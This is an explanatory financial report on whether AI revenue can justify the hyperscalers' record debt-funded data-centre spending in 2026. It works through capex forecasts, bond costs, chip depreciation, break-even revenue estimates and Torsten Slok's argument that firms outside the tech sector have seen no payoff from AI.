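# Whether AI revenues justify hyperscalers' debt-funded capital spending in 2026

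## The spending, the borrowing and what "justified" would mean

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Most rent computing power to other firms, while Meta has built mainly for its own services. For years they paid for their buildings and machines with their own cash. In 2026 the cost of AI data centres outgrew that cash, and they began to borrow on a record scale as interest rates were rising. Investors and economists have since argued over whether AI will bring in enough money to justify the debt.

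### What the companies are building, and for how much

Capital spending, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets. For a hyperscaler these are mostly servers full of AI chips, the networks that link them, the buildings that house them and the equipment that powers and cools them. The mix matters because these assets wear out at very different speeds. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' figures, Alphabet told investors in October that about 65% of its third-quarter technical spending went on servers and networking gear with useful lives of around six years. Alphabet has to earn that money back within roughly that time. The other 35% went on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years.

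Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. If a company buys $60 billion of servers with a six-year life, it pays the cash up front, but its reported profit falls by only $10 billion a year for six years.

The usual headline figures are about $800 billion of capital spending in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Both are forecasts by the rating agency Moody's, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). They cover the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, a neocloud (a smaller company that borrows heavily to rent out AI chips).

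The companies' own guidance suggests that the 2026 figure of $800 billion is, if anything, slightly low. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. Oracle expects to spend $90–95 billion, as Holloway (2026) reported in *Oracle Q1 Results*, but over a fiscal year that ends in May 2027. Adding it gives $810–835 billion. Oracle also expects its net cash outlay to be no more than $70 billion, because some customers prepay or bring their own hardware, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, an account of Oracle's September call with analysts. On that narrower basis, the five companies' total is $790–810 billion, and CoreWeave's spending would add to it.

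Figures for 2027 are much less certain. Amazon has said only that it will spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet that its spending will "increase significantly". Forecasters give dollar estimates, but they do not all count the same companies. S&P Global Ratings, in *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), includes SpaceX. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, includes four Chinese companies.

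| Forecast or tally | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance, in Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740bn | about $1tn "seems likely" |
| Moody's, in 金融界 | the same four, Oracle, CoreWeave | $800bn | over $1tn |
| S&P Global Ratings | the same four, Oracle, SpaceX | no figure | over $1.3tn |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | the same four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957bn | over $1.5tn |

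Forecasts have mostly been too low. Earlier in 2026, S&P Global expected the five hyperscalers to spend about $750 billion that year, or 38% of their revenue, and to reach $1 trillion only in 2029, according to FI Desk's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. Spending could also fall short of forecasts. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Moody's expects shortages of chips and power to make building slower and more expensive in 2027.

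Only part of this money goes to AI. Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) noted in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The research firm CreditSights estimated in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* that AI infrastructure would take about 75% of the hyperscalers' capex for the year. By that estimate, $600 billion of the $800 billion total is the fairer number to compare with AI revenue, because using the full amount would overstate AI spending by a third.

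### Why rich companies started to borrow

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to borrow the shortfall, raise it from shareholders or take it from reserves.

A very profitable company can still spend more cash than its operations bring in, as Alphabet did in the third quarter of 2026. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that operations brought in $42.3 billion of cash and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving it $9.1 billion short. Yet it reported a profit of $26.2 billion, largely because only $8.4 billion of depreciation was deducted from profit that quarter, while the full $51.4 billion came out of cash. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes (a kind of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares, far more than it needed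 to cover the shortfall.

Some of that shortfall looks temporary. Unpaid customer bills, growing inventory, tax payments and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash, and without them Alphabet would have covered its capex with about $8 billion to spare. But its plan for the year implies capex of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, which is more than the third quarter's cash flow would cover even with the $17.4 billion added back.

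The same thing is happening across the group. Moody's compares its figure of $800 billion for 2026 capex with the $644 billion of cash flow, after dividends, that the six companies generated in the twelve months to June. The gap is roughly $150 billion, though the periods don't quite match. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, found that the five hyperscalers had gone from funding themselves almost entirely to using outside capital in about 18 months. New debt equalled 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026. By early September they had sold $223 billion of bonds in 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to a Jefferies strategist quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants' AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*.

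Managers justify borrowing to build faster by saying that customers are waiting. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, granted that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but called the moment "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Sellers can be expected to talk this way, but a company that really does have customers waiting, and rivals ready to serve them, has a reason to spend ahead of its income.

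Gibson (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* that S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. S&P's models generally assume that revenue growth speeds up in 2028 while capex growth slows. Lenders in 2026 are therefore relying on an improvement that S&P does not expect to begin for another two years.

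Besides issuing bonds, hyperscalers take on off-balance-sheet commitments, which are obligations they do not record as debt, such as leases that have not yet begun or guarantees of another firm's borrowing. Meta, for instance, owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion. It will contribute its share, about $8 billion, and then pay rent on the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has guaranteed part of the lease payments of Fluidstack, a start-up that rents computing capacity from the builder TeraWulf, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026).

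Moody's put the five hyperscalers' adjusted debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026 and their further spending commitments at $2.8 trillion, of which $1 trillion was for data centre leases that had yet to start. Alphabet's commitments, for example, include energy and inventory that it will use to earn revenue, so it would be wrong to treat the $2.8 trillion as hidden borrowing. But Moody's warned in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that the lease figures may be too low, because accounting rules leave companies a good deal of judgement over what to include.

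### What the money costs

A bond's yield is the yearly return it pays at its current price. If a company sells a ten-year bond for $1,000 and pays $60 a year on it, the yield is 6%. Ten-year US government bonds yielded roughly 5.3% in early October, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), so the company would pay about 0.7 percentage points more than the government. This difference, called the spread, is about 70 basis points, since a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.

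Suppose investors grow nervous and the bond's price drops to $950. A new buyer still gets $60 a year, plus $1,000 at the end, for less money, so the yield rises to about 6.7% and the spread doubles to 140 basis points. The company pays nothing extra on the old bond, but it will have to pay a higher interest rate on its next one. An extra 70 basis points on $100 billion of new debt adds $700 million a year in interest.

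A company's bond yield can rise simply because government yields have risen, for example because of inflation or public borrowing. A wider spread between the two is a better sign that investors have come to doubt the company, though a large supply of new bonds can also widen it.

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to default. A bond is investment grade if it is rated BBB- or better (Baa3 on Moody's scale), which means the agency judges default unlikely. Investors call lower-rated bonds high-yield, or junk. Many agencies and lenders also compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents). EBITDA is a rough measure of the cash available to service debt. A company with $300 billion of debt and $100 billion of annual EBITDA owes three times its annual EBITDA.

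Relative to EBITDA, the borrowing looks modest. The hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and their EBITDA by $323 billion, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026), so the extra debt is a little more than one year of the extra earnings. But EBITDA is calculated before depreciation, so it leaves out the cost of the chips. That hardly matters for a software company, but when a company must replace most of its equipment about every six years, EBITDA makes its debt look easier to carry than it is.

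Shareholders want a higher return than lenders because they get paid last. A company's cost of capital is the average return that its lenders and shareholders require, weighted by how much each provides. Ignoring tax, if half of a company's money comes from lenders who want 6% and half from shareholders who want 10%, its cost of capital is 8%. An investment has to earn more than that to be worth making.

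### Three questions in one word

People who ask whether AI revenue "justifies" the spending may be asking whether lenders will be repaid, whether the investment will earn more than its cost of capital, or whether customers gain enough from AI to keep buying it. The answers to these questions can differ, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

A hypothetical company has an older business that brings in $100 billion of cash a year. It borrows $50 billion for six years at 6% and buys servers. After running costs, the servers bring in $8 billion a year for six years and are then scrap. That totals $48 billion, which is less than the servers cost even before interest. The company owes its lenders $3 billion of interest each year and the $50 billion at the end, which together come to $20 billion more than the servers bring in. The older business easily covers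 that gap, so the lenders are safe and the shareholders bear the whole loss.

If the servers bring in $10.5 billion a year instead, the project returns about 7%. That is below the 8% cost of capital, though the project looks successful because it earns more than the 6% interest. The lenders accept 6% only because the older business backs the loan, and the shareholders, who own that business, want to be compensated for the risk they have taken on.

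A neocloud has no older business whose profits could repay its debt. If its servers bring in $8 billion a year on $50 billion of debt, its lenders lose money along with its owners. CoreWeave's ability to repay its lenders therefore depends almost entirely on the return its servers earn, while Alphabet could repay its lenders even if its servers earned a poor return. Oracle is somewhere between the two.

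Fast-growing AI sales can't show on their own that customers benefit. Token spending is what customers pay for AI use, which sellers meter in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose two firms each spend $1 million a year on tokens. One saves $3 million worth of work, while the other is experimenting and saves nothing. The seller books the same revenue from both, but only the first firm has a good reason to renew. Benefits to customers also don't guarantee good returns for investors. If competition cuts the first firm's bill to $300,000, the firm gains more than before and the data centre's owner earns less.

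Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in October and November 2026 that AI had raised neither revenue nor profit margins outside the tech sector, so the customers who must ultimately cover the spending have little reason to keep paying. His evidence comes from what he calls the "S&P 493", the S&P 500 share index without the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla), though that group still includes Oracle, a tech company.

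S&P, the rating and research group, has described a similar danger. According to iStart, it found that businesses had yet to see broad, measurable returns from AI, and said that disappointment could lead them to rethink their projects and credit markets to limit funding for the build-out. In CFO Dive, its analysts described the main risk as "the transition from cash to debt-funded investment before returns validate the spending".

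This argument matters for lenders only if customers really are gaining little from AI, rather than gaining in ways that are slow to appear in company accounts. Customers would then have to cut their token spending by enough that the data centres earned less than they cost. Even then, most hyperscalers could repay their bonds from their search, shopping or software businesses, and the lenders who financed the neoclouds would suffer first.

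## How much revenue the data centres need

A data centre has to earn enough to cover its running costs, the wear on its equipment and the return owed to the people who paid for it. A simple calculation of that amount shows which of the disputed assumptions matter most.

### A $100 billion example

An illustrative $100 billion data centre consists of $60 billion of chips that last five years and $40 billion of buildings and power equipment that last twenty. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that one gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $41 billion. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said it can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At those prices, $100 billion buys 2 to 2.4 gigawatts, and a site of that size would use roughly as much electricity as two million American households.

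The chips lose $12 billion of value a year and the buildings $2 billion, so depreciation is $14 billion. If the owner borrows the whole $100 billion at 5.5%, interest is $5.5 billion a year. Running costs, such as electricity, staff and repairs, add about $4 billion. The owner therefore needs about $23.5 billion of revenue a year to break even. Each of the other rows in the table changes only one input.

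| Illustrative case | Depreciation | Interest | Running costs | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year chips, 5.5% interest | $14bn | $5.5bn | $4bn | $23.5bn |
| Interest at 6.5% | $14bn | $6.5bn | $4bn | $24.5bn |
| Chips last six years | $12bn | $5.5bn | $4bn | $21.5bn |
| Chips last three years | $22bn | $5.5bn | $4bn | $31.5bn |
| Neocloud borrowing at 15% | $14bn | $15bn | $4bn | $33bn |

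For a company that can borrow cheaply, the life of the chips matters much more than the interest rate on its bonds. An extra percentage point of interest adds $1 billion a year. Chips that last four years instead of five add $3 billion. Chips that last only three years add $8 billion, as much as raising the interest rate from 5.5% to 13.5%.

For a neocloud that borrows at 15%, interest is the largest cost, ahead of chip depreciation. If its chips also lasted only three years, it would need $41 billion in revenue a year.

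If anything, chip life matters more than it does in the example. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion, or 68%, is computing equipment. At that share, cutting the equipment's life from five years to three would raise the annual cost of a $100 billion site by about $9 billion.

### How long the chips keep earning

Companies choose the useful lives of their assets, subject to accounting rules and their auditors. According to *ai capex*, a page of an anonymous research wiki, CoreWeave has lengthened its figure from five years to six, about the same as Alphabet's. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its figure for most servers to five and a half years. They were buying similar machines in the same market, so these opposite changes suggest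 that nobody knew the right number.

A longer accounting life raises reported profit without bringing in any money. If the owner of the $60 billion of chips extends their accounting life from five years to six, reported profit rises by $2 billion a year. But if the chips stop earning after three years, half their cost is still on the books, and the company has to deduct that $30 billion from its profit.

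A chip is economically useful only for as long as customers will pay enough to rent it. An owner may switch off a working chip because its rent no longer covers its electricity and upkeep, or retire it early to free power for a newer chip that does more work with the same electricity. Both power and chips were scarce in 2026. A shortage of power tends to shorten the life of old chips, while a shortage of chips lengthens it.

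The investor Harris Kupperman argues in Futurism's *Cloud Burn* that the cost of replacing ageing parts will quickly overtake what a new data centre brings in, and that revenue would have to rise tenfold to break even. Replacement costs are a real risk, but the tenfold figure is less useful because it depends on the revenue he started from, and AI sales have been growing fast.

Rental prices are better evidence of how long chips keep their value than either side's assumptions, but they have moved in both directions. Amazon cut its standard price for renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, by 44% in June 2025. That November, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that a batch of H100s had been rented again at 95% of the original price after its first contract ended. In January 2026 Amazon raised the price of reserved time on the H200, a slightly newer chip, by about 15%. Intrator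 has an interest in showing that chips hold their value, and one batch doesn't prove much. Still, rising prices for ageing chips are hard to reconcile with the claim that a chip is worthless after three years.

But these prices come from a period of shortage. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* quotes Van Nieuwerburgh as writing that "today's shortage can support attractive pricing" but can't establish what prices will be once the data centres now under construction open. Hyperscalers will use the chips they bought in 2026 mostly after that.

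Chips can also last the full five years and still not earn back their cost, because rents may fall during that time. Suppose the rent on the $60 billion of chips drops by 30% a year. To recover their cost over five years, even before interest and running costs, the chips have to bring in $21.6 billion in the first year, falling to $5.2 billion by the fifth. An owner who started at $12 billion a year, expecting rent to hold steady, would recover little more than half of the $60 billion.

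Most of this risk probably falls on shareholders. In a March draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh observed that hyperscalers use much of their own capital to buy computing equipment, while outside lenders mostly finance the longer-lasting buildings and power supply. Loans secured on the chips are the exception. He compared these loans with the established business of aircraft leasing, where lenders can count on the asset keeping some value, and noted that AI hardware has a shorter economic life and can become obsolete much faster. A lender that seizes three-year-old chips may find they are worth far less than the loan.

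### What shareholders would need

The $5.5 billion of interest in the example leaves out the shareholders' return. Replacing it with a 9% cost of capital, which includes that return, raises the revenue needed to $27 billion a year: $14 billion for depreciation, $9 billion for lenders and shareholders, and $4 billion for running costs.

Moody's expects the hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026. On the same assumptions, they would need $216 billion of revenue a year to justify that spending: $112 billion for depreciation, $72 billion for the required return and $32 billion for running costs.

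Several things are missing from this figure, and they don't all push the same way:

- Not all the spending is for AI. If AI takes 75% of it, as CreditSights estimated, the AI part needs $162 billion a year, and shopping, ordinary cloud services and other businesses have to justify the rest.
- Investors' capital shrinks as depreciation pays it back, so charging 9% on the full amount every year is too harsh. A calculation like that for a mortgage, in which a level payment covers both the return and some of the original sum, brings the $216 billion down to about $190 billion.
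- Companies pay tax on their profits. At the US federal rate of 21%, this could add up to $19 billion, though less in practice because companies can deduct interest.
- The companies will build again next year. Five years of spending at the 2026 rate would need about $1 trillion of revenue a year, and the hyperscalers plan to spend more in 2027 than in 2026.

The last of these is by far the largest. A company whose AI revenue comfortably covers the data centres it has opened may still earn too little to cover the ones it is building.

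### Published estimates

Estimates of the revenue needed have risen along with the spending. In 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia put it at $600 billion a year, and in 2025 analysts at JPMorgan put it at about $650 billion. The consulting firm Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) puts it at $2 trillion a year by 2030, $800 billion of which Bain could not account for.

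In September 2026, Bain raised its estimate of required AI revenue to $6 trillion a year by 2031 (Cooter, 2026, *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*). In October, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated a total of $8.5 trillion through 2030, and Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, published an updated model. These figures are much closer than they look, because some are annual and others cumulative, and they cover different places and periods.

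| Estimate | Revenue needed | Spending it has to justify | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, in Cooter | $6tn a year by 2031 | $1.5tn a year by 2031 | Capital spending is 25% of revenue |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, in EconoTimes | $3.55tn a year once the sites are mature | Nearly $9tn in the US, 2025–2032 | 10% return before any debt financing, six-year equipment |
| Gartner | $8.5tn in total through 2030 | Announced AI capital spending | 12% return on invested capital |

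Bain's revenue figure assumes that capital spending equals 25% of revenue. Its 2025 forecast used the same ratio, with $500 billion of annual investment requiring $2 trillion of revenue, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The revenue target tripled in a year because the spending forecast tripled, to $1.5 trillion. The 25% ratio is open to question. S&P Global expected the hyperscalers' capital spending to reach 38% of their revenue in 2026, and at that ratio $1.5 trillion of spending would require $3.9 trillion of revenue.

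A company that spends a quarter of its revenue on equipment has three quarters left for wages, research, marketing, tax and profit. Bain's $6 trillion is therefore closer to the revenue of a comfortably profitable AI industry than to the revenue needed to break even. If companies spent $1.5 trillion a year for five years, they would need about $2 trillion a year in revenue by the method in the $100 billion example. Bain expects existing consumer and business uses of AI to be worth up to $1.8 trillion by 2031, which is $4.2 trillion short of $6 trillion but only slightly short of $2 trillion.

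That comparison makes the builders' position look better than it is, because data centre owners won't receive all of the $1.8 trillion. Bain's broader argument doesn't depend on the exact ratio. In *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, Quinn (2026) argues that AI has to create new sources of growth as well as make existing work more productive. Bain's candidates include AI in search, self-driving vehicles, robots and new drugs. If Bain is right, the investment could disappoint even if customers get good value from the AI they already use.

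Like the $100 billion example, Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation starts from the cost of the data centres, but it assumes much higher running costs. In his central case, running costs take half of revenue, and the rest pays for the buildings, the equipment and the investors' return. In the example, they take $4 billion out of $27 billion, or about 15%. That $4 billion covers little beyond electricity, which by one estimate costs $1–2 billion a year for each gigawatt.

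With Van Nieuwerburgh's margin, the $100 billion data centre would need $46 billion a year instead of $27 billion, and the whole of 2026's spending would need $368 billion instead of $216 billion. At his construction cost, the $46 billion is about $19 billion per gigawatt. His own estimate for the 188 gigawatts he expects to be running in the US by 2032 works out to the same amount per gigawatt. The right figure depends partly on who owns the site, because a landlord that rents out bare computing power has fewer costs than a company that also writes software, supports customers and sells the service.

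His estimate is sensitive to the two main unknowns, operating costs and how long equipment lasts. If operating costs take two thirds of revenue instead of half, the revenue needed rises from $3.55 trillion to $5.38 trillion a year. If equipment lasts three years instead of six, it rises to $5.7 trillion. Revising the construction forecast made much less difference. His September version had $10.3 trillion of investment and needed $3.725 trillion of annual revenue.

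The main disagreement is whether a gigawatt can bring in $19 billion a year. *AI Capex & Datacenters*, part of the same anonymous wiki, records an estimate by the investor David Sacks that a $50 billion, one-gigawatt site could bring in $25–30 billion a year and pay for itself in about two years. Someone replied that this was revenue before most costs, and that the owner would clear about 10% of the purchase price each year and take closer to ten years to recover it.

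At Sacks's figure, the site would be comfortably profitable, even with Van Nieuwerburgh's costs. At the critic's figure, it would clear $5 billion a year, but depreciation alone would be $7 billion a year with the earlier example's cost split and lifetimes. The chips would reach the end of their useful lives long before the ten years were up. Sacks was also counting what businesses pay for AI, and much of that may go to the makers of models and applications instead of the owners of the chips.

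The lowest of the 2026 estimates is $1.35 trillion a year, from the venture investor Tunguz in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*. Revenue is roughly $150 billion today, so it would have to grow 55% a year for five years. When he wrote, Google's cloud business was growing faster than that, and Amazon's and Microsoft's were growing more slowly. But such a rate gets harder to sustain as revenue grows, and even this estimate is about equal to the current revenue of the whole business software market.

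### Gartner's $3.5 trillion of possible write-downs

Gartner estimates that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 but expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion, a gap of $4.9 trillion. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects sales of AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, but no more than 30% of AI revenue to count towards the underlying investment. If the $4.4 trillion is an annual figure, as seems most likely, the owners would get at most $1.3 trillion of it that year. Most of the money would go to companies that sell AI products without owning much hardware.

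This usefully corrects forecasts that compare total AI sales with the cost of the data centres, but the 2030 end date makes the gap look worse than it is. Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, including $6 trillion in the last four years. About 80% of the investment would therefore be no more than four years old at the end of 2030. Servers bought that year with a six-year life would keep generating revenue until 2036, and buildings for much longer, but the $3.6 trillion excludes revenue after 2030.

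If spending stays on its current path, Gartner doesn't expect owners to reach a 12% return until the end of 2032 at the earliest. Some of the $4.9 trillion may therefore be revenue that arrives late, though it may also never arrive. A 12% return is also a demanding target, though shareholders might reasonably insist on it for a risky investment.

Gartner concludes from this shortfall that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030. An asset is impaired when it can no longer earn back its value recorded in the accounts, and the owner then has to write that value down. According to *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026), the exposure would exceed $4 trillion through 2032.

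The $3.5 trillion, nearly half of all the spending Gartner forecasts, is the value that would be at risk if AI providers kept spending at their current pace. It isn't a prediction that companies will lose that much, and they would presumably build less if they saw revenue fall short. A company that writes down equipment doesn't use up any cash, since it spent the money when it bought the equipment, but it is admitting that shareholders won't get all of that money back.

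Write-downs would hurt neoclouds most, because chips make up much of what they own and also secure their loans. Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, because they face cost pressure and lack a distinctive business model.

Other companies could buy their chips. A buyer that paid $4 billion for equipment that originally cost $10 billion would have less to recover, so it could profitably charge much lower rents than the first owner could. Customers would benefit, but hyperscalers that had paid full price for similar chips would have to compete with those rents. Some of their own equipment would then become unprofitable to run sooner than they assume in their accounts.

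## Company accounts outside the tech sector

Data centre owners can close a gap of trillions of dollars only if customers pay far more for AI than they do now. Customers have a reason to pay more if AI earns or saves them more than it costs, and their accounts should eventually show whether it does. Slok spent much of 2026 looking for such gains outside the tech sector and found none.

### What Slok compared

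The best-known version of Slok's argument is Apollo's short note *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* (24 October 2026), which begins with the claim that AI has "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Slok split the S&P 500 into the Magnificent Seven and the other 493 companies, then tracked each group's inflation-adjusted revenue per worker (a rough gauge of how much each employee produces) and profit margin (the share of sales kept as profit). According to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026), both measures were rising at the seven and flat at the 493.

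An earlier version of the economist's margin chart, reported in *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026), shows that margins at the Magnificent Seven rose from about 15% in the first quarter of 2023 to 25% in the first quarter of 2026, while those of the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 stayed near 10%. Revenue per employee rose 20% at the seven between early 2023 and mid-2026 but fell 14% at companies in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US firms, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?* (2026).

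In February, Slok wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*). On 30 June, in *AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector*, he argued that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" that margins at the 493 will eventually rise. Software companies can build AI into their products almost overnight, but hospitals, banks, utilities and manufacturers must first redesign how they work and organise their data. Slok expected a "painful repricing" of shares if the gains took "five years rather than five months".

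In August, Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, broke the margins down by sector.

| Sector | Profit margin, according to Slok in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Health care | Half its 2015 level |
| Consumer staples, such as food and household goods | Stuck near 6% |
| Consumer discretionary, such as cars and clothing | Stuck near 8% |
| Energy and materials | Has lost most of its 2022–23 gains |
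| Real estate | Moving sideways |

A few sectors had improved, but Slok thought this looked like a recovery from an ordinary downturn. The October note also claimed that big companies outside tech were pulling back and had begun to treat token spending as a cost that reduces their margins.

By November, Slok (2026) was reporting in his daily newsletter, *The Daily Spark*, that investment-grade corporate bonds were yielding around 6%, and he described the AI trade as "wobbling". He also observed that most American companies had locked in low interest rates during the pandemic, so higher rates had done them little harm. Old loans protect hyperscalers less because they are borrowing so much now. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* reports that forecasters expect growth in hyperscaler capital spending to slow sharply in 2027, which leaves the build-out more exposed if higher financing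 costs or political opposition lead companies to cut back.

### From customers' margins to the debt

Slok argues that a company will pay a high price for computing power only if it gets higher sales, higher profits or large savings in return. Ma (2026), in *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*, quotes him as saying that the cost of producing more compute exceeds the benefit it delivers to users. If that is right, customers will eventually refuse to pay enough to cover the cost, and data centres will earn less than their owners and lenders assumed.

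The word "entirely" in the June note is an overstatement. The 493 are important customers, but consumers, start-ups, governments and foreign companies also buy AI, and Meta uses it mainly to sell advertising. Some hyperscalers could earn a decent return even if the average American manufacturer never did.

A bigger problem with using customers' margins as a warning sign for the debt is that they could improve while the outlook worsens for whoever financed the chips. In the same June note, Slok argued that if the cost of tokens falls towards zero, there won't be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for compute surges. Cheap tokens might well lift margins at the 493.

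Apollo is a large lender and investor, with about $1 trillion under management. Dubitsky (2026), a critical commentator, says in the blog post *AI Bubble* that Apollo's commitments to AI debt total nearly $80 billion in 2026 alone, most or all of it clients' money, and asks whether the firm believes its own economist. Apollo's lending is compatible with its economist's view when a hyperscaler's older business backs the loans, but the two are harder to reconcile for any loan that depends on AI revenue.

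Apollo's interests are mixed. In his note about 6% yields, Slok concluded that high-quality credit had become more attractive than shares, which is convenient for Apollo because it sells credit. But Apollo also lends to AI data centres, so the claim that AI customers gain nothing is awkward for it. Slok is also not simply an AI pessimist. In *Torsten Slok Is Cautiously Bullish On AI*, Kotlikoff (2026) introduced a November podcast with him by remarking that Slok was, on balance, much more optimistic than his host.

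### How large a saving would show

A hypothetical company has $10 billion of sales and $9 billion of costs, a profit margin of 10%. It spends $40 million a year on AI, including the staff time needed to make it work, and saves $100 million of other costs. That is a very good return, $2.50 for every dollar spent. Ignoring tax, it raises the company's margin to 10.6%.

If a third of similar companies did equally well and the rest saw no change, the average margin would rise from 10% to 10.2%. That rise would be visible on a chart only if margins were otherwise very stable for a few years.

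| AI spending | Saving in other costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.00bn | 10.0% |
| $40m | $100m | $1.06bn | 10.6% |
| $40m | None | $0.96bn | 9.6% |
| $1bn | $2.5bn | $2.50bn | 25.0% |
| $1bn | None | $0 | 0.0% |

At $40 million, an excellent return and a total loss differ by only one percentage point. Slok writes that the 493 are "spending heavily on AI", but if they were getting nothing in return, their margins should have fallen by roughly what they spent, unless something else made up the difference. Their flat margins are consistent with spending that is still small, or with savings that roughly cover it.

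That weakens "zero financial payoff" as a description of what customers have gained so far. But it doesn't help the data centre owners much, because they need customers to spend far more. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, US sites must bring in $3.55 trillion a year once they are mature. If companies with combined sales of $20 trillion paid $2 trillion of that, they would be spending 10% of their sales on AI, as in the bottom two rows of the table. At a 10% margin, the bill would equal their entire profit. Gains too small to see in the accounts can justify today's AI bills, but not bills of that size. Slok's charts are most useful for showing that customers' gains are nowhere near the amount the build-out eventually requires.

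### Savings that go to somebody else

Even a large gain from AI might barely raise profit margins, because competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose two rival insurers each have $10 billion of sales and $9 billion of costs. Both adopt AI, and each saves $200 million a year after paying for it. They then cut prices to win customers, until their sales fall to $9.8 billion each. Each still makes $1 billion, and its margin rises only from 10% to 10.2%. If neither has cut staff, revenue per worker has fallen by 2%.

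AI has barely helped these insurers on Slok's two measures. But if either insurer dropped AI, its costs would return to $9 billion while it could charge no more than its rival, so its profit would fall to $800 million. Both therefore have a strong reason to keep paying for AI, which gives their suppliers a secure source of revenue.

What matters to the supplier is the difference between a customer's profit today with AI and what that profit would be today without it. A chart from 2023 to 2026 shows how the customer's profit has changed since 2023. The two differences are the same only if nothing else has changed, including rivals' prices.

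Economists would normally deal with this by finding a control group, such as companies in the same industry that barely use AI. Slok's comparison doesn't have one, since it averages all 493 companies together, including heavy users, light users and companies that haven't started. The Magnificent Seven can't serve as a control group either, because they differ from the rest mainly in what they sell. Nvidia's margins rise when other companies buy its chips, whether or not the buyers benefit. Slok draws this distinction in the August note, where he finds the gains in "the sellers' margins, not the buyers'". In another August comment, reported by Fortune (2026), he described the boom's profits as funded by investors instead of earned from customers.

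Depreciation also lags far behind capital spending at some of the seven, including Alphabet, so their profits look better now than they will later. As depreciation catches up, it will weigh on margins at the companies Slok treats as the winners.

### Everything else that moves a margin

Tariffs alone could hide the AI gain in the earlier example. If the company with $10 billion of sales imports $1 billion of goods, a tariff increase of ten percentage points costs it $100 million, unless it can raise prices or make its suppliers absorb the cost. That lowers its margin by one percentage point, more than the 0.6 points it gained from AI. Higher interest payments and fuel bills can hide gains in the same way, and both long-term interest rates and fuel prices rose in 2026.

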